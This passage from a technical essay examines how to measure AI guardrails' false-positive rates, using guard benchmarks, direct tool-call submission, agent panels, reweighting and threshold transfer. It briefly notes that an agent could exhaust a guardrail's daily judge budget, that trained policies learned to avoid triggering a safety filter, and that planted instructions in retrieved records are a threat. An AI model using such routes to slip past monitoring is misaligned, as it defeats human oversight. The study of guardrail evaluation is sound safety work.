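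When a benchmark does include responses, they often come from a few small models. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) reports that, among three common datasets, the responses in BeaverTails came from Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model, those in Aegis 2.0 from Mistral-7B, and those in Egida from ten open-weight models. BeaverTails is still in use. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) tests a new guard on it, and *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) includes it among seven benchmarks. The responses in *TRACE* are more recent, but they come from two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and from copies of both edited to stop them refusing. A company whose agent writes differently from these models cannot assume that a guard will make the same errors on that agent's output.

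Stored text also omits the agent's internal activations, which some guardrails, called probes, read. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tests such probes by keeping the harmless items and the threshold fixed while changing the underlying model. It counts a probe as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubles or falls by at least half.

### Actions sent straight to the guardrail

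An evaluator can also test a complete guardrail system by sending it actions that no agent proposed. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) did this by submitting each tool call directly to a guardrail that checks calls in stages. The guardrail applies fixed rules first, then pattern matching and a trained classifier. A separate language model judges unclear cases, and a person can make the final decision.

Fokou first tried the test with real agents, but the three language models refused every harmful task, so the results were the same with the guardrail on or off. Direct submission avoids this problem by sending the guardrail a fixed list of actions and estimating how often it blocks them.

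The over-restriction test used a list of 50 legitimate actions, such as installing packages, building software, writing files and sending email. The default configuration blocked none of them, and the maximum-security configuration blocked 18, or 36%. The configurations differ only in that the default lets seven types of action skip the trained classifier, because it had wrongly flagged many harmless examples of them.

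If the 50 actions were a random sample, 0 blocks would be compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 7.1%. This upper limit comes from the exact 95% interval. It is the rate f at which 50 harmless actions would all pass with a probability of only 2.5%, so

(1 − f)⁵⁰ = 0.025.

The sample is too small to distinguish a guardrail with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, which Anthropic reports for auto mode, from one whose rate is ten times higher. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) uses similar arithmetic to set alarm thresholds and requires at least 59 harmless examples to support a limit of 5%. Supporting a limit of 0.4% at the same confidence would take about 750 examples with no false alarms.

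Repeating the test on the same 50 actions could also give a different result. Of the 18 blocks, 14 came from the classifier and 4 from the language model that judges unclear cases. Fokou attributes those 4 to random variation between runs, because the commands follow the same path in both configurations. If all 4 had occurred in the default run, its false-positive rate would have been 8%.

The interval also assumes random sampling, but Fokou chose the actions. A list of 50 file reads might have produced no blocks in either configuration, while 50 emails might have produced many in the stricter one. The paper does not state whether the same 50 actions were used to decide which types should skip the classifier. If they were, the guardrail was partly fitted to the actions it was tested on.

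Submitting actions one at a time leaves out parts of the system that depend on earlier events. By default, the language model judges at most 100 actions a day, after which the system relies on the earlier stages. An agent that proposes many unclear actions could use up this allowance, which would change how the guardrail treats its later actions. The system also limits which tools an agent can see at any moment, but Fokou could not test this because the test program bypasses it.

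### A panel of reference agents

In a panel test, the evaluator runs the same tasks with the same group of agents behind each guardrail and averages the results. Unlike a stored list, the test can include what each agent does after a block. It estimates the panel's average over-restriction rate, which may differ greatly from the rate for any one agent.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested one classifier on replies by two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. The classifier, DonkeyRail, flags an email reply if it closely resembles records the agent has retrieved, because the agent might be passing on instructions that someone planted there. Each model wrote 192 legitimate replies. At the same threshold, the classifier wrongly flagged 70 of Luna's replies (36%) and 98 of Sol's (51%). A panel of the two models would give a false-positive rate of 44%, which is too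 high for Luna and too low for Sol.

If the two models are a random sample of the agents that companies might use, the standard error of the panel's average, calculated from the gap between the two rates, is about 7 percentage points. Reducing it substantially would require more agents rather than more replies from these two.

A panel's average does set a limit on each member's rate, though often a loose one. Let cᵢ be the share of the panel's safe proposals that come from agent i, let fᵢ be the false-positive rate on that agent, and let F be the rate for the whole panel. Then F = Σᵢ cᵢfᵢ. No term in the sum can be negative, so

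fᵢ ≤ F / cᵢ.

In a panel of ten agents with equal shares, an average rate of 3% could come from a rate of 30% for one agent and zero for the other nine. The average also sets no limit on the rate for an agent outside the panel.

Lamb and colleagues encounter the same problem with formal guarantees. They prove upper limits on the error rate of a fine-tuned guard model, assuming that future responses come from the same source as the labelled sample. The source can be a mixture, such as Egida's ten models, but the guarantee then covers only the mixture as a whole, not any single model in it. A change to the model, its system prompt or the users' prompts also invalidates the guarantee. To restore it for the same guard, someone has to label a sample of the new responses and run the guard on them once.

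A small panel can still be enough to rank guardrails that differ greatly, as with the household configurations whose overall ranking was the same for both planners. For similar guardrails, the evaluator should publish each agent's rate as well as the average, because the ranking may differ between agents.

### Rates reweighted to a particular agent

If an evaluator knows how often a guardrail blocks each kind of safe proposal, a company can calculate the false-positive rate for its own agent. Let f̂ₖ be the measured block rate for safe proposals of kind k, and let vₖ be the share of the company's agent's safe proposals that are of that kind. Then

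estimated false-positive rate = Σₖ vₖ f̂ₖ.

This design holds the guardrail's block rate for each kind fixed and lets the mix vary. Statisticians call this assumption *covariate shift*, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each outcome for a given input does not. Reinforcement learning researchers use the same idea in *off-policy evaluation*, which uses data from one policy to estimate how another would perform.

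Suppose a log contains 1,000 safe proposals from one agent. Ten are near the boundary, and the guardrail blocked 2 of them. It also blocked 2 of the other 990, so the false-positive rate in the log is 0.4%. For an agent with 10% near-boundary proposals, the estimate is

0.9 × 2/990 + 0.1 × 2/10 = 2.2%,

which is more than five times the logged rate.

The estimate is imprecise because it depends mainly on ten proposals. Its standard error is

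√(0.9² × 0.002 × 0.998/990 + 0.1² × 0.2 × 0.8/10) = 1.3 percentage points.

The exact 95% interval for 2 blocks out of 10 near-boundary proposals is 2.5% to 56%, so the new agent's overall rate could be from about 0.4% to 5.7%. Logging more routine work would hardly narrow that range. If the evaluator instead collected 500 near-boundary proposals and the guardrail still blocked 20% of them, the standard error of the overall rate would fall to about 0.2 percentage points.

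The method also requires the log to contain every kind of proposal the new agent makes. If 5% of the new agent's safe proposals are database migrations and the log contains no migrations, the guardrail might block all of them or none. The false-positive rate is then uncertain by 5 percentage points, however large the log is.

The other condition is that the block rate within each kind is the same for both agents. Xiao's results show how this can fail. Both models did the same four tasks equally often, and the table shows how many of each model's legitimate replies the classifier flagged.

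| Task | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary acknowledgement | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Quotation | 37 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Paraphrase | 2 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| Reuse of a template | 31 of 48 | 48 of 48 |

Reweighting Luna's rates by task would predict 70 flags for Sol, because the mix of tasks is identical, but Sol received 98. It received more because it followed the instructions better. In the quotation and template tasks, Sol reproduced the full source text in 93 of 96 replies, compared with 30 of 96 for Luna, and the classifier flagged every complete copy from both models.

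If the evaluator also separates complete copies from incomplete ones, Luna's rates predict about 97 flags for Sol, almost exactly the actual number. So reweighting can work well when the kinds match what the guardrail reacts to. But such a division is easier to find after seeing both agents' results than before, when the estimate would be useful.

Broad labels such as "harmless prompts that look harmful" are unlikely to meet the condition. The middle-layer probe that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested blocked 26% of the benign prompts matched to harmful ones and 15% of a sample from OR-Bench. An evaluator who treated both sets as the same kind of prompt would get a different estimate depending on which set they used to measure the block rate.

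### The worst rate over a class of policies

An evaluator who doesn't know which agent a company will use can instead fix the guardrail and a class of policies, then estimate the highest false-positive rate that any policy in the class could produce. This rate is an upper limit for every policy in the class.

A guardrail's worst false-positive rate across a class of policies is almost useless if the class contains every possible policy. Suppose a guardrail wrongly blocks one safe command. Its false-positive rate is 100% on a policy that proposes only that command, so every guardrail with at least one such error has the same worst rate. To get a useful limit, the evaluator has to restrict the class, for example to policies that make at most 10% of their safe proposals near the boundary.

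The over-restriction rate is a weighted average of the block rates for each kind of proposal, so it is highest at an extreme of the permitted mixes. If the share of near-boundary proposals is capped and the guardrail blocks them more often than routine ones, the worst policy is one that reaches the cap. The evaluator can find this worst case with the reweighting formula, without running new agents. The formula's usual conditions still apply, including that the block rate within each kind does not depend on the agent.

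The choice of cap can decide which guardrail looks better. For guardrails A and B in the table near the start, A has the lower worst rate if the cap is 3% (0.79%, against 1.12% for B), but B has the lower worst rate if the cap is 10% (1.40%, against 2.18% for A). If one guardrail allows everything another allows, its worst rate on the same proposals cannot be higher under any cap, so changing the cap cannot reverse their order.

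An evaluator could avoid choosing kinds by testing many agents and recording the highest rate, but this gives only a lower bound on the worst rate, because an untested agent might have a higher one. For DonkeyRail, testing Luna alone would have suggested a worst rate of 36%, and adding Sol would have raised it to 51%.

### Comparing guardrails at equal detection

A guardrail can reduce its false positives by blocking less, so a low false-positive rate means little unless the guardrail also catches unsafe proposals. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) reports an extreme case in which the guard Qwen3Guard-4B flagged no safe items on the TraceSafe benchmark but caught less than 1% of the unsafe ones. Hu tested general-purpose language models as content moderators and found that OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 9.8% of harmless items and missed 54.1% of harmful ones, while Gemma-2-9B wrongly flagged 27.2%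 and missed 7.5%. These figures alone do not show which model would over-restrict more if both caught the same share of harmful items.

Harsh and colleagues' results show that comparing two guardrails at similar detection rates can reverse which one wrongly flags more safe items. The precision and recall they published imply that ShieldGemma wrongly flagged 12% of safe items and Qwen Guard 46%. But Qwen Guard caught 84% of unsafe items, and ShieldGemma caught 45%. Qwen Guard can label an item "controversial", which Harsh and colleagues at first counted as unsafe. When they counted that label as safe, Qwen Guard's detection rate fell to 47%, close to ShieldGemma's, and it wrongly flagged 7% of safe items, compared with ShieldGemma's 12%.

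For guards that produce a score, an evaluator can do this more precisely by adjusting each guard's threshold until all of them catch, say, 80% of the unsafe proposals, and then comparing their false-positive rates. The result may depend on the level chosen. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) instead compares detection at equal false-positive rates. A different combination of detectors caught the most misaligned outputs at each of three rates, 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

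Matching guardrails on detection rate also depends on the agent, because that rate is an average over the kinds of unsafe proposal the agent makes. Suppose guardrail E catches every blatant unsafe proposal and 60% of subtle ones, while guardrail F catches 80% of both. If an agent's unsafe proposals are half blatant and half subtle, both guardrails catch 80%, so their false-positive rates can be compared directly. If 90% are subtle, E catches only 64%. E would then need a stricter threshold to match F, and would probably block more safe proposals as a result. At equal detection, E could therefore have a lower false-positive rate than F with one agent and a higher rate with the other, even if both agents make identical safe proposals.

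Thresholds often fail to carry over to new data. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) fitted a probe and a threshold in each of 20 domains, then tried them in the other 19. A threshold that gave 5% false positives in its own domain gave a median of 7% elsewhere, but at least 26% in the worst twentieth of these tests. A threshold set to catch 95% of cases in its own domain caught as few as 25% in another. On AgentDojo, the benchmark that hides instructions in an agent's data, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* set a threshold for at most 10% false positives but measured 18.67% (14 of 75) on the test cases. The paper calculates that a result this high would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same source.

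Some agents, like the three models in Fokou's first attempt, propose no unsafe actions to match on. An evaluator can then take unsafe actions from another agent or write them, as Fokou did. In that test, the default configuration blocked 277 of 280 attacks and the stricter one blocked all 280. Because detection was nearly equal, the 36-point difference in false positives is a reasonable comparison of the two configurations on that list of actions. The comparison may not hold for a real agent's unsafe proposals, which could be harder to recognise.

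### Retries and adaptation

Tests on stored proposals, or on actions sent directly to the guardrail, do not capture an agent's retries after a block, and reweighting the results by kind of proposal does not add them. Suppose the reweighted false-positive rate is 2.2%, but the new agent resubmits every wrongly blocked proposal twice and the guardrail blocks it both times. For every 100 original proposals, there are then 6.6 blocks among 104.4 proposals, a rate of 6.3%.

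Logs from a live agent include retries, but only that agent's. In principle, an evaluator could reweight whole sessions instead of single proposals, according to how likely each agent is to produce the same sequence of actions. This quickly becomes impractical as sessions get longer, because the weights for the individual steps multiply. Suppose the logged agent chooses between two equally common commands at each of 20 steps, and the new agent chooses one of them 90% of the time. By the usual rule of thumb for effective sample size, about 20,000 logged sessions would give as much information as one session with the new agent.

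A live panel captures retries directly for the agents in it, but a worst-case analysis captures them only if its policy class specifies how policies respond to a block. If the class includes a policy that resubmits the same wrongly blocked command indefinitely, and nothing stops the session, the worst false-positive rate approaches 100%.

Adaptation over a longer period is harder to include in a panel test. The drone policies that trained with a safety filter came to rely on it or learned to avoid triggering it, depending on the penalty. A test on agents that had never trained with the filter would have missed both behaviors. An evaluator can include adaptation by letting each agent train with each guardrail before measuring the rates. But the agents then differ from one guardrail to the next, so the test estimates the combined effect of the guardrail and the training. Running every trained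 agent behind every guardrail would help separate the two effects, though the number of runs would grow with the square of the number of guardrails.
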